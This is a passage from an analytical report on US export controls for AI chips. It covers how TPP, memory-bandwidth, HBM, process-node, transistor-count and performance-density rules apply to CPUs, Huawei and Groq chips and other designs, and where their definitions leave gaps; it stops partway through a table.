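The score can also cover chips that BIS may not have meant to control, such as central processing units (CPUs). A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's ordinary software, and in an AI server it usually coordinates the work of several accelerators. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that BIS left CPUs off its list of chips covered by 3A090 but included them in the list for 3A991.p, which it updated at the same time. CSET concluded that BIS probably did not intend to control CPUs, or did not expect them to reach the threshold for some years.

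But the list only gives examples, and a CPU is plainly a digital processing unit. CSET examined more than 900 AI chips and found that three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need only a notification. The Xeons are a better example of accidental coverage than the D1, which Tesla developed to train neural networks.

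These Xeon CPUs score highly because Intel has added circuits that multiply matrices, so that customers can run AI models without sending the data to a separate accelerator. CSET reported that Alibaba Cloud was advertising Xeons for running models and that the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. CSET knew of no CPUs that developers were using mainly to train new models.

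CPU makers rarely publish TOPS figures, so CSET calculated them by multiplying each core's operations per clock cycle by the number of cores and the number of cycles per second. This calculation requires choosing a clock speed, because a CPU has a guaranteed base speed and a higher "boost" speed that it can reach when conditions allow.

A CPU similar to a large Xeon might have 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At a boost speed of 2.9 billion cycles per second, it would perform 380 trillion operations per second and have a TPP of about 3,040. At a base speed of 1.9 billion, its TPP would be about 1,990. If the chip had an area of 1,500 square millimetres, its boost-speed score would put it in 3A090.b, but its base-speed score would leave it outside 3A090 entirely.

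CSET used the all-core boost speed where the manufacturer published one. That fits the instruction to calculate the maximum theoretically possible, but some CPUs can run faster when only a few cores are busy or when the owner overrides the normal limits. CSET asked BIS for guidance. Some of the world's most common processors therefore already pose a much milder form of the measurement problem that analog chips pose.

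Covering these CPUs is less clearly a mistake. There is little reason to exempt a chip that does the same matrix arithmetic as an accelerator just because it is called a CPU. BIS has said it is concerned about China's use of finished models as well as their training, and CSET warned that an exemption could free China's scarce AI chips for training. But CSET also expected controls to push Chinese customers towards domestic CPUs and cost American companies revenue. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

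Manufacturers can also avoid this simply by disabling the matrix circuits. Intel had already disabled a different feature on its 2021 desktop CPUs, first through low-level software and later by physically cutting it off. The physical method would give BIS more confidence, since a buyer might reverse a software lock.

### Older scores for computers

BIS and its foreign counterparts had been scoring computers for decades before they scored AI chips. From the early 1990s, they used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. This metric gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one, and it discounted additional processors according to how they were connected. As computers began to use large numbers of ordinary processors, the calculation became complicated and the results less informative.

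In 2006, the United States switched to adjusted peak performance, following an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or a trillion weighted operations per second. Vector processors, the basis of many early supercomputers, apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. They presumably got the higher weight because they could stay closer to their peak speed on scientific problems.

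| Score | Weight of a 16-bit operation, if a 64-bit one counts as 1 | Adjustment for the type of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | 0.5 | Discount for additional processors, depending on their connections |
| Adjusted peak performance | 0 | 0.9 for vector processors, 0.3 for others |
| 2022 chip score | 0.25 | Fixed factor of 8 for analog units |
| TPP | 0.25 | None, but the chip must have a digital processing unit |

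Adjusted peak performance is a poor measure of AI hardware because it ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. Nvidia rates the H200 at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. As a non-vector processor, the chip scores about 20 weighted teraflops, well below the limit of 70 in the 2023 control list. An accelerator without 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, no matter how quickly it could train a model.

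One commenter complained in 2022 that the old limit, on adjusted peak performance, was inconsistent with the new one, on TPP. BIS answered that adjusted peak performance describes a whole computer, while TPP describes a single chip. A computer with four H200s would exceed both limits.

The distinction between vector processors and others also became outdated. Ordinary CPUs gained instructions that work on short lists of numbers, mainly for video and sound, and began to resemble the machines meant to receive the higher weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) addressed this in a related entry on technology for designing processors. It limited the term "vector processor unit" to designs whose registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation, can each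 hold at least 32 elements. The stated aim was to separate short vectors from those of traditional supercomputers.

The same rule raised the threshold for signal processors from four to eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. It also extended the signal processors' exemption for multimedia instructions to the other processors in that entry. BIS explained that CPUs by then used such instructions too. TPP has no comparable exemption, so when Intel added matrix circuits to its Xeons, the circuits' full speed counted.

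Such revisions take time even when they only change a number. The limit on adjusted peak performance rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 in 2023. Wassenaar members agreed to one of the increases in December 2015, and it took effect in the United States in September 2016, after the president had sent Congress a legally required report.

The entry that uses adjusted peak performance would not have covered analog machines either, because it applies to "digital computers". The 2022 chip score was the exception, and it was in effect from 21 October 2022 until the revised entry replaced it on 17 November 2023.

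## Memory limits and the separate memory stack

These scores all measure arithmetic and leave out how quickly data reaches the processor. Two newer US rules are based on that speed instead. Since December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor, to China. Since January 2026, BIS has also used a chip's memory bandwidth to sort licence applications for China. Both rules fit accelerators that keep model weights in separate memory chips, but some accelerators store them elsewhere.

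### Why generating text depends on memory bandwidth

HBM is made of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), manufacturers connect the layers of a stack with tiny vertical wires and mount the stack on the same base as the processor. This base has room for far more connections than a circuit board. An H200 has six stacks, each with 1,024 data wires. Each wire carries about 6.25 billion bits per second, so a stack delivers 800 gigabytes per second and all six deliver 4,800. A graphics-memory chip, the kind used in gaming cards, has 32 faster wires and delivers about 112 gigabytes per second.

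Engineers want this much bandwidth because processors have improved faster than memory, a problem that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. To keep an H200 busy with 8-bit numbers, the software has to use each weight on about 206 tokens before it fetches the next.

That is easy in training or when a model reads a prompt, because the chip can process many tokens together. But when the model writes an answer, it has to generate each token before starting the next, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every token.

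Suppose a dense model has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. Generating a token for a single user requires reading all the weights once. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 69 tokens per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, and the chip's arithmetic units can perform 1,979 trillion per second, enough for about 14,000 tokens. At 69 tokens per second, those units are idle more than 99% of the time.

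Operators reduce the waste by answering many users at once, so that the chip can apply each weight to one token from every text before it fetches the next weight. However, the model also keeps a record of the earlier tokens in each text, called the key-value cache, which differs from user to user. If each text's cache takes up 5 gigabytes, the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and the caches for 14 texts. The chip then reads 140 gigabytes to write one token for each text and produces about 480 tokens per second in total, which is still only 3% of what its arithmetic speed would allow.

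Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built two products around this difference. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same processor, which performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Both therefore have the same export-control score, a TPP of 8,000. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, gets 1.6 trillion bytes per second from memory that is probably not HBM. The 950DT, meant for writing answers, gets 4 trillion. With the 70-gigabyte model, the limit for a single user would be about 23 tokens per second on the 950PR and 57 on the 950DT.

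### The control on HBM stacks

BIS could control HBM separately because one company makes the stacks and another joins them to the processor later. AI Frontiers estimates that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of HBM and that it accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip. Without imported stacks, a Chinese chip designer might have processors but no suitable memory for them.

Paragraph 3A090.c controls HBM "having a 'memory bandwidth density' greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this density as the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or, if the stack is in a package, by the area of the package. The paragraph also covers DRAM that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standards if it exceeds the threshold.

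Each memory stack in an H200 delivers 800 gigabytes per second and measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, so its density is 800 ÷ 121, or 6.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A graphics-memory chip that delivers 112 gigabytes per second from a package of 12 by 14 millimetres has a density of 0.67. BIS stated in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The measure therefore separates HBM from ordinary memory well, and exporters can calculate it from the bandwidth on a data sheet and the dimensions of the package.

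Exporters need a licence to send this memory to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. By default, BIS refuses the licence if the recipient is headquartered in one of those places. A licence exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice means older ones. To use it, the exporter must be based in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company designing the finished chip and ship directly to the factory that packages it. If an outside factory packages the chips, it must send them back to the exporter, which must check that no stacks are missing.

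Paragraph 3A090.c stops covering an HBM stack once a manufacturer has packaged it with logic, if the package's "dominant function" is processing. BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished chip would be sufficient. But those controls depend on TPP and performance density, so a weak processor could have a lot of HBM without needing a licence under 3A090.

AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies took advantage of this in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that customers in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' falling revenues that the practice had stopped. BIS could argue that the dominant function of such a package was memory, not processing, but an official would have to judge each product. The rule is clearer that a stack permanently attached to a chip that only controls the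 memory remains under 3A090.c.

### The January 2026 limits for China

Nvidia's H20 shows why a score based only on arithmetic was not enough for finished chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the 2023 thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes it as a degraded H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power. Yet Nvidia rates the H20's memory at 4 trillion bytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion. For a single user of the 70-gigabyte model, the H20 could generate about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

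The licence policy that took effect on 15 January 2026 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which must be below 21,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application case by case only if the chip's "total DRAM bandwidth" is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Otherwise, it applies a presumption of denial. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X, at about 6,000, are below the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's newer B300, which Epoch AI puts at 8,000, exceeds it. BIS didn't explain how it chose the figure, but both limits are just above the MI325X's specifications.

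Meeting the limits is only the first condition. The policy applies to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and the chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exporters have to certify that:

- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers
- the total TPP shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product
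- the buyer will screen its users, including those who connect remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, or a sample from it, before export.

The notes to the rule define total DRAM bandwidth as "the aggregate memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second" between the chip and its DRAM chips. The total includes DRAM in the same package, such as HBM, and DRAM outside it, such as graphics memory. Exporters must count DRAM links "regardless of wherever those circuits are located and however those circuits are accessed", unless they have already counted those links as "interconnect bandwidth", which covers the data a chip exchanges with anything outside its package.

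The exception leaves a gap even for conventional chips. Suppose a chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from its HBM and another 3,000 from a shared pool of DRAM elsewhere in the server. If the exporter reports the pool as interconnect bandwidth, the chip's total DRAM bandwidth counts as 4,000, although it can read 7,000. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the policy sets no limit on it, though an official who noticed the figure could still refuse the licence.

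### Memory that the definitions miss

The HBM control applies to memory as a product, while the January limit applies to the link between a processor and its memory. The table shows how both rules apply to designs that store weights in other ways.

| Design | Does the HBM control cover the memory? | Total DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in the same package as a processor | Only before packaging | Counted in full |
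| Graphics memory on a circuit board | No, its density is too low | Counted in full |
| DRAM bonded onto the processor | Probably, if someone sells it before bonding | Counted, if it is a separate chip |
| DRAM with processing circuits on the same chip | Unclear | Unclear, possibly zero |
| Weights in static memory (SRAM) on the processor | No | Zero |
| Weights in analog flash memory | No | Zero |

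Graphics memory passes the scope test because the rule names it, and the measurement test because an exporter can add up the links. A card with 16 graphics-memory chips would have a total bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes per second, well below the limit, and could write 26 tokens per second for one user of the 70-gigabyte model. The low bandwidth figure correctly reflects the card's weakness at this task.

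Whether the rule counts the bandwidth of DRAM joined directly to the processor depends on how the manufacturer builds the chip. If it makes the memory separately and attaches it, there is a DRAM chip, and the exporter has to count the link, however short. The rule already counts HBM in the same package, so an exporter could hardly argue that closer memory is exempt. But if a factory makes the DRAM cells and the processor on one piece of silicon, there are no separate DRAM chips for the bandwidth to run "between".

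The same difficulty arises when engineers put small processing circuits inside a DRAM chip. Most of the data then never leaves the chip, so its external bandwidth could stay below 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre even though the internal circuits read the weights much faster. If official guidance treated the internal connections as DRAM bandwidth, exporters would also need to know which ones to add up.

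SRAM, which usually stores each bit in six transistors, takes up far more space than DRAM but is much faster and can sit on the processor itself. Groq, an American designer of chips for running models, rates its first chip at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. The chip's 230 megabytes of SRAM deliver 80,000 gigabytes per second, more than twelve times the second limit of 6,500. But that limit counts only DRAM bandwidth, which is zero for this chip, so the chip meets it automatically and only TPP can exclude it from case-by-case review.

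The 70-gigabyte model would need about 305 of these chips to hold it. Each token would pass through them in turn, and each chip would need about 3 microseconds to read its share of the weights. If the links between chips added no delay, one user could receive about 1,100 tokens per second, compared with 69 on the H200.

Rules that add up TPP across chips, such as the half-of-American-sales condition and the 12-million threshold for remote access, do constrain this design because it needs so many chips. The 305 chips have a combined TPP of 1.83 million, over a hundred times that of the single H200 that could hold the same model. A single Cerebras wafer-scale processor, which also keeps weights in SRAM, would exceed the per-chip TPP limit. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and even if the dense rate were only a tenth of that, the processor's TPP would be 200,000.

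But a designer who cared only about generating text could leave out most of the arithmetic units. Each 8-bit weight needs two operations per token, so memory delivering 80 trillion bytes per second can support only 160 trillion operations per second when the chip handles one token at a time. A chip with that speed would have a TPP of 1,280. Every threshold for processors in 3A090 starts at 1,600 or more, so the chip would not need a licence under that entry, and the January policy would not apply to it. Changing the number format would not change the TPP, because with 4-bit weights the chip performs twice as many operations at half the bit length.

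Such a chip would be poor at training and at reading prompts, and a system built from it would need even more chips to hold each user's cache. The chip might be uneconomical for most purposes, but it shows that TPP is a weak substitute for a bandwidth limit. When a chip generates one token at a time, a TPP of 1,600 is enough to use 100 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth, about fifteen times the January limit.

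The IBM and Micron flash chip uses analog in-memory computing, multiplying in the cells that store the weights, so there is no weight bandwidth to measure. If the word "digital" also keeps a purely analog chip outside 3A090, neither of the January limits matters. A manufacturer could also put stacks of fast flash beside a conventional digital processor and read the weights from there, and the DRAM figure would still be zero. Paragraph 3A090.c is less definite about flash, since it states that HBM "includes" DRAM but not that it includes nothing else.

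BIS could not fix the January definition just by adding SRAM. The H200 also has small on-chip memories, which together deliver tens of thousands of gigabytes per second, so it would exceed 6,500 gigabytes per second. To avoid this, BIS would have to count only the memory that holds a model's weights, but in a chip like Groq's the same SRAM can hold either weights or temporary results. BIS could instead measure how long the smallest system that can hold a reference model takes to read all the model's weights. For the 70-gigabyte model, that would be about 15 milliseconds on the H200 and 0.9 milliseconds on the 305 Groq chips. The test would work for DRAM, SRAM and digital flash, but not for analog cells that do the multiplying themselves.

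### How well the substitutes perform

Gaps in the definitions matter only if chips without HBM are useful. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* states that all leading accelerators use HBM and that other memory gives "sub-optimal performance". AI Frontiers made a similar claim in February 2026 and included Huawei among the chipmakers that use HBM. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR chip early that year, probably with a version of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones and laptops.

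Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, possibly from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR would account for half of the chips, about 43% of their combined TPP and 31% of their combined memory bandwidth. If these estimates are right, a large part of Huawei's chip output no longer depends on HBM. Those chips are best suited to processing prompts, and Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for chips that generate answers.

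A newer Chinese design is meant to replace HBM in both tasks. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) describes the DF1000, a Shanghai start-up's chip that stacks conventional memory with a 14 nm processor. The company claims 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about half the H200's figure, and 6.4 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, a third more than the H200's. If the chip has enough memory for the 70-gigabyte model, it could write up to 91 tokens per second for one user.

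The DF1000 would have a TPP of 8,320 and a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,400 gigabytes per second, so an American chip with the same specifications would just meet both January limits. The DF1000's memory would need to cover 3,200 square millimetres, about four times the area of an H100 processor, to bring its bandwidth density down to the HBM threshold. But according to a report that TrendForce cites, Dongfang Suanxin's suppliers are all Chinese, so a control on imported memory may not affect them.

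These are the company's own figures, and it did not expect to ship the first chips until the end of 2026. Its founder, Wei Shaojun, acknowledged that stacking often increases the share of defective chips and that limited access to advanced manufacturing caps performance. The DF1000 is good evidence that Chinese engineers have an alternative design, but not yet that they can mass-produce it.

Nvidia's use of Groq's technology is better evidence for SRAM. Nvidia licensed the technology in late 2025, for $17 billion according to *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. In March 2026, it presented products that combine Groq chips with its own Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has the world's largest allocation of HBM and evidently still found SRAM useful for running models. But it paired the Groq chips with processors that have HBM,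 which suggests SRAM supplements HBM more than it replaces it.

It is doubtful whether Groq chips will reach China. Two people told Reuters that Nvidia was preparing a version it could sell there, and one of them said it would not be a weakened model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). Nvidia later ruled out a "China-specific" product, according to the same site's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, but that would not exclude sales of the standard chip.

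### HBM supply in China

Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the 2024 control took effect, which suggests that the substitutes are not as good. AI Frontiers reports that they stockpiled about 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before the control, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already collected. Epoch AI puts the total at more than 10 million and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

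China's HBM production is growing from a low base. AI Frontiers estimated that China could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM is much lower. It covers only Huawei's share of the supply, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of a smaller producer's, so the gap comes mostly from different estimates of how much HBM China can make. Epoch AI also allows five months between the start of memory production and a finished AI chip, which lowers the figure for a year of rapid expansion.

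Either way, the shortage is severe. Even with stockpiles, smuggling and the 950PR, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's. With Chinese HBM alone, the share would be about half a percent. Epoch AI converts chips into H100s by TPP, so these figures don't account for differences in memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would be 1.4% of Nvidia's.

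The constraint may not last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, by which point the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. Huawei's published plans still include fast memory, with bandwidth rising from 4 trillion bytes per second on the 950DT to 14.4 trillion on a chip due in late 2028. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Huawei expects better HBM from its suppliers. So the control on HBM is probably still limiting China's production of AI chips, although chips like the 950PR have made it less restrictive.

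The memory shortage also affected the January licence policy. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, argued in a letter that scarce DRAM would limit the number of licences, because exporters had to certify that sales to China would not cause a shortage in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported the letter on the day the rule took effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports.

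By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China although it had US permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Chinese customers were also running short of export-compliant cards and of Nvidia chips to rent abroad. The 6,500-gigabyte limit therefore affects few shipments for now. It would matter more if sales resumed, or if BIS reused the definition in a rule that covered more kinds of chip.

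## Process node, die area and transistor count

The company that designs a chip knows its speed and memory bandwidth, but the foundry that makes it may not. The foundry receives a layout file from the customer, prints the circuits on silicon and sometimes sends the result to another company for packaging. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore based some rules on the process node and the shape and number of the transistors, which a foundry can check for itself. BIS also uses the chip's area in a score meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. In using all of these measures, BIS assumes that transistors do the arithmetic.

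### What a process node label means

Manufacturers usually name a process node after a length in nanometres. For decades, the name matched the length of certain parts of the transistor, according to Intel's *Redefining Compute Through Process and Packaging*. Today the names mainly show the order of the generations, and each manufacturer chooses its own. In 2021, for example, Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7".

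Smaller transistors save energy because their gates have less capacitance, meaning they hold less charge per volt. Each time a circuit switches, it has to charge a gate and some wiring, which takes roughly C × V² of energy, where C is the capacitance of the gate and wiring and V is the supply voltage. If a new node cuts capacitance by 30% and voltage by 10%, each switch takes 0.7 × 0.9², or 57%, of the energy it took before, so the chip can perform about 76% more operations per watt.

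Lowering the voltage is difficult with planar transistors. When the channel is very short, a gate that touches it only from above can't shut off the current completely, so the transistor leaks. Engineers solved this with a non-planar design, the FinFET, which raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it. Intel (2026) dates its first FinFETs to 2011. In the newest designs, which are also non-planar, the gate surrounds the channel entirely. Intel (2025) claims this reduces leakage and keeps the circuits stable at lower voltages.

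Futurum Research's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape Diamond Rapids CPU Design* (2026) reports Intel's claims that performance per watt rose by 20% from Intel 7 to Intel 4, 18% from Intel 4 to Intel 3 and 15% from Intel 3 to Intel 18A. These gains compound to 63% between 2021 and 2025. TSMC, the largest foundry, states that its N2 process uses 25 to 30% less power than N3E at the same performance. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* warns that such figures come from test chips and don't translate directly to a particular product.

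The process node is a reasonable but rough guide to a digital chip's efficiency, which also depends on the chip's design and number format.

### The advanced-node definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses its definition of an "advanced-node integrated circuit" mainly to decide which factories American suppliers may help. If a factory in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo makes such chips, exporters need a licence to send it anything for chip production that is subject to US export rules. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that this requirement covers goods and technology not on the control list. The requirement also applies to research lines that may never make chips in volume.

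A logic chip, which processes data instead of storing it, meets the definition if it has "a non-planar transistor architecture" or a technology node of "16/14 nanometers or less". Intel introduced FinFETs, which are non-planar transistors, at 22 nm. Its Ivy Bridge and Haswell processors, which went into ordinary laptops in the early 2010s, therefore meet the definition even though their node is too old to qualify by itself.

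The transistor-shape test is useful because manufacturers choose their own node labels, so a foundry couldn't escape the definition by calling its FinFET process "18 nm". For the label itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 text refers to a figure of node ranges in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast. The roadmap has had later editions, such as IRDS's *More Moore* (2020).

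The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already had trouble with this roadmap in its definition of advanced memory. In 2022, it set the threshold for DRAM at an "18 nm half-pitch", half the distance between repeating features. In December 2024, it replaced that label with the roadmap's physical values for the same generation, so DRAM counted as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A month later, BIS acknowledged that the roadmap's values came from a theoretical model and missed some actual products. It changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, and added a third way to qualify, more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer). The definition for logic chips still relies on the roadmap's label, but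 chips can also qualify by the shape of their transistors.

### The foundry presumption

Before 2025, BIS told foundries to look more closely at any order for a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could reach the control thresholds. A dishonest customer could also order a die just below that count and have someone else package it into a controlled product. The foundry was unlikely to notice, because contracts may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file doesn't readily show how fast the chip will be.

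The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore turned to "verifiable technical metrics". A foundry knows the node because it runs the process, and it can settle the transistor count with the packaging company. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. They can rebut the presumption in any of these ways:

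- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised attests that the chip's TPP, the export-control score for speed, and its performance density put it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

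For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text omits 2028, so a literal reading returns the limit to 30 billion for that year, though BIS presumably meant 35 billion. The rule also made the first route harder to use from 13 April 2026. Until then, a designer based in Taiwan or certain partner countries counted as authorised if it agreed to have its foundry report details of its chips to BIS. After that date, the designer must also have applied for approved status, and its authorisation lapses 180 days after the application.

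The same note contains a worse slip. Its last paragraph covers chips that a foundry must presume are controlled if no approved designer has vouched for them. The preamble describes these as chips with a transistor count "exceeding" the limit, but the legal text says "below" it. Foundries were supposed to get a bright-line rule, but a literal reader would have to treat a chip as controlled because it had few transistors, while an earlier paragraph of the note clears it for the same reason. Nobody is likely to read it that way.

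The initial list of approved designers includes Nvidia and AMD, as well as Cerebras, IBM, Micron, Microsoft and Nokia, which have all built machines that work differently from a GPU. Approved designers can vouch for their own chips, so they don't need a transistor count. Groq and Lightmatter were not on the list. The count therefore matters most for smaller companies, including some with the most unusual designs. Even approved designers have to attest to a chip's TPP, which may not exist for an analog chip without digital processing units.

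### Counting the transistors

BIS allows a foundry to count transistors in two ways. The foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors per square millimetre that the process can produce. If the result is too close to the limit, or above it, the foundry can use design software to count the transistors in the layout file. Only dies at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, count towards the package's total.

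BIS warns that the quick method may give a transistor count much higher than the true one. For example, according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, the density commonly assumed for TSMC's 5 nm process was 171 million transistors per square millimetre, but one of Apple's processors averaged only 134 million. For a die of 200 square millimetres, the assumed density gives 34.2 billion transistors, which is above the limit, and the observed density gives 26.8 billion, which is below it.

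Angstronomics argues that the assumed density was wrong. The formula behind it covers logic circuits but not SRAM or analog circuits, so it is a poor guide to chips made up mostly of those. Counting transistors from the chip's layout avoids this problem, and any foundry can do it. For digital chips, the transistor count passes the measurement test.

Transistor count works less well as a proxy for computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a product with a confirmed count below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. But the H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800, or nearly 200 points per billion transistors. A similar design with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the main threshold of 4,800. With 40 billion, it would have a TPP of about 7,900, although it could not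 include high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS may have set the limit this high to avoid restricting large processors for phones and laptops.

Groq's first chip, for example, has 26.8 billion transistors on 725 square millimetres of 14 nm silicon, by the company's figures. Its TPP of 6,000 places it in 3A090.a, but its transistor count is below 30 billion, which is low enough to rebut the presumption. At Groq's density of 37 million transistors per square millimetre, a 14 nm die would reach 30 billion only at about 810 square millimetres. That is close to the largest die a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, so nearly any product with a single 14 nm die would fall below that threshold, however fast it was.

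Rebutting the presumption doesn't remove the chip from the entry, so anyone who knows that its TPP is 6,000 still needs the licence. But BIS wrote the rule for foundries that don't know a chip's TPP and whose customers may be lying about it.

### Performance density

In 2022, the main chip control applied only to chips with a high performance score, so buyers could order more of a smaller chip instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density (total processing performance, or TPP, divided by chip area) in 2023 to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

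An H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into eight chips of about 102 square millimetres, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be 19.4. Since a density of 5.92 is enough for full control when TPP is at least 1,600, all eight would need the same licence as the H200.

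To escape the controls, Nvidia would have to spread each chip's circuits over more silicon. Above 334 square millimetres, the density would fall below 5.92 and the chip would move to 3A090.b, the lighter control for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. It would leave the entry altogether only above 618 square millimetres, where the density falls below 3.2. At that size, the eight chips would take up six times as much silicon as one H200. The limit is stricter for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, whose density has to be below 1.6.

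The 2023 entry did not cover Nvidia's H20. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is just under the limit of 2,400, and its performance density, calculated on the same 814 square millimetres, is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2.

The workaround also still works for very small chips, because no density threshold applies below a TPP of 1,600. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would together match an H200's TPP. Under the 2022 threshold, four chips would have been enough. Buyers would now have to connect more chips, which would lose some performance.

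### Which area counts

The area in the formula is not simply the size of the chip. It covers only "logic dies manufactured with a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". In its December 2023 answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained how this works in practice:

- Exporters count the whole of a non-planar logic die, including any SRAM on it.
- If a package contains several small dies, known as chiplets, exporters leave out the planar ones.
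- If logic dies sit on top of each other, exporters count every level.
- HBM doesn't count, because it is memory.

BIS added that it knew of no single logic die with both kinds of transistor and invited companies to submit examples.

BIS didn't say why it left out planar chiplets, but there is a good reason to do so. Old silicon is cheap, and without the exclusion a designer could dilute a chip's density by adding a large planar die that did nothing useful. But the exclusion creates a problem for a chip made entirely on an older process.

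Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that the company began using in 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It was a 28 nm planar die of no more than 331 square millimetres. Its TPP would be 736, and a package with four of these dies would have 2,944. To get the performance density, an exporter would have to divide 2,944 by zero. The result depends on what the exporter does next:

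| Treatment of the missing area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
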